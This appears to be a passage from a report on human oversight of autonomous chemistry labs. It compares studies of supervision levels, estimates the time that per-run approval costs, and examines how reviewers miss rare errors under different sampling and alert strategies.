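Of these studies, the Polybot experiment comes closest to comparing levels of oversight. When the researchers kept the old prediction model, results continued to decline. But both models used the narrower ranges, so the comparison tested the change of model, not the whole human contribution. The advisor had recommended that change, and a program could have made it automatically. Dailing, in *“AI advisor” helps self-driving labs share control*, reports that the team wants future software to learn from the researchers' decisions, which could eventually make some of those decisions unnecessary.

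The Liverpool contest compared chemists with a language model, and the Óptima study compared supervision by an agent with supervision by a person. In both, the two sides made different scientific choices, so the results do not isolate the effect of oversight. None of these studies ran the same agent on the same campaign under several levels of supervision.

Researchers could test this directly by running the yield campaign under per-round approval, under exception-only oversight and with no supervision. Each version would contain the same planted faults, such as a partial transfer and a swapped pair of vials. The researchers would record the true final yield, the faults that people caught and the hours those people spent. Three repeats at each level would make nine campaigns of five working days, or nine weeks on one robot. That is expensive for a single laboratory, though it costs much less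 than building one.

Existing records of human effort are hard to compare. In Toronto, the researcher took three control actions, all in the first 52 minutes, but also sent messages that changed what the agent did. Dai and colleagues describe one main change of strategy in a 64-trial study. Counting interventions gives a click on an approval card the same weight as a decision to change the search space, so hours of expert time would be a better measure.

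### What per-round approval costs

The A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would have taken a chemist about 3.5 hours a day, including weekends, and faster laboratories would require far more review time.

| Laboratory | Experiments a day | Review at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| A-Lab, 2023 | 21 | 3.5 hours |
| Liverpool's mobile robot, 2020 | 86 | 14 hours |
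| LineOne, a solar-cell laboratory (estimated capacity) | 216 | 36 hours |

Waiting for a chemist to be available can delay a loop more than the review itself. If each experiment takes an hour and depends on the last, an unattended loop could finish 43 experiments in less than two days. If a chemist who works eight hours a day had to spend ten minutes approving each one first, the loop would start about seven experiments a day and need more than six working days. Approving a batch at a time avoids most of the delay. The yield campaign's 40 search reactions come in five batches, so the chemist would approve conditions only five times.

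The time an expert spends approving an experiment hardly matters when the experiment is slow. Scheurer and Reuter point out that testing is usually the slowest step in catalyst research, because researchers must watch for degradation over long periods. If a test takes a week, a ten-minute expert review adds almost no time, whereas a poorly chosen test wastes the week.

Human review is worthwhile when the errors it catches would have done more harm than the time lost to reviewing. Suppose 1% of runs contain an error that the software misses, and a reviewer catches half of these. The reviewer would then catch one error in every 200 runs, after about 33 hours of work. That time is well spent if the error would have misdirected a month of experiments or ended up in a paper, but it is far too much if the error would only have ruined a single vial.

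### What reviewers miss

The assumption that a reviewer catches half of all errors may be too optimistic. A chemist who has approved 100 good runs in a row may approve the next one without much thought. Leonel da Silva and colleagues cite psychological research in which people trusted a machine's recommendations even when human judgement might have been better. But not all scientists are so trusting. The same paper cites surveys by the publisher Wiley in which the share of researchers using AI rose from 45% to 62% between 2024 and 2025, while the share worried about false AI statements rose from 51% to 64%.

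Rare errors are especially easy to miss. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task like baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading chromatograms is a different task, and trained chemists may do better. But a well-run loop also makes errors hard to spot, because nearly everything the reviewer sees is fine.

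A laboratory could plant a few known errors among the runs to measure how attentive the reviewers are and to let them see errors more often. It would have to keep the false results away from the optimiser.

Reviewing fewer runs leaves more time for each, but the choice of runs matters. For example, monitoring misses 3 faults in the earlier campaign of 300 samples.

| Runs a person reviews | Time at ten minutes each | What the review tends to miss |
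|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 50 hours | Faults that leave normal-looking data, and rare errors once attention fades |
| A random 10% | 5 hours | Most one-off faults |
| Results far from the prediction | 2–3 hours | Errors that agree with the prediction |
| The best five results | Under an hour | Falsely low results that steered the search away |

A random sample of 30 runs has only a 27% chance of including at least one of the 3 faults. If the reviewer finds no faults in those 30, the fault rate could still plausibly be as high as 9.5%, or about 28 faulty runs. Random sampling is much better at finding problems that affect many runs, such as a wrong calibration file, because almost any sample will include some of the affected runs.

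Reviewing only surprising results is more efficient, but it depends on the prediction. Suppose the surrogate model predicts a yield of 62% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and software calls a chemist when a result is more than two standard deviations away. A false reading of 85% would trigger a review, but a partial transfer that lowered the yield to 55% would not. If the model's uncertainties were accurate, about 14 of the 300 runs would also trigger a review by chance.

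At the A-Lab, a reviewer who checked only surprising results would have missed the main problem, because the disordered crystals looked like successes. Spending ten more minutes on the same fit might not have helped either, because the reviewer needed to compare it with fits to known disordered compounds.
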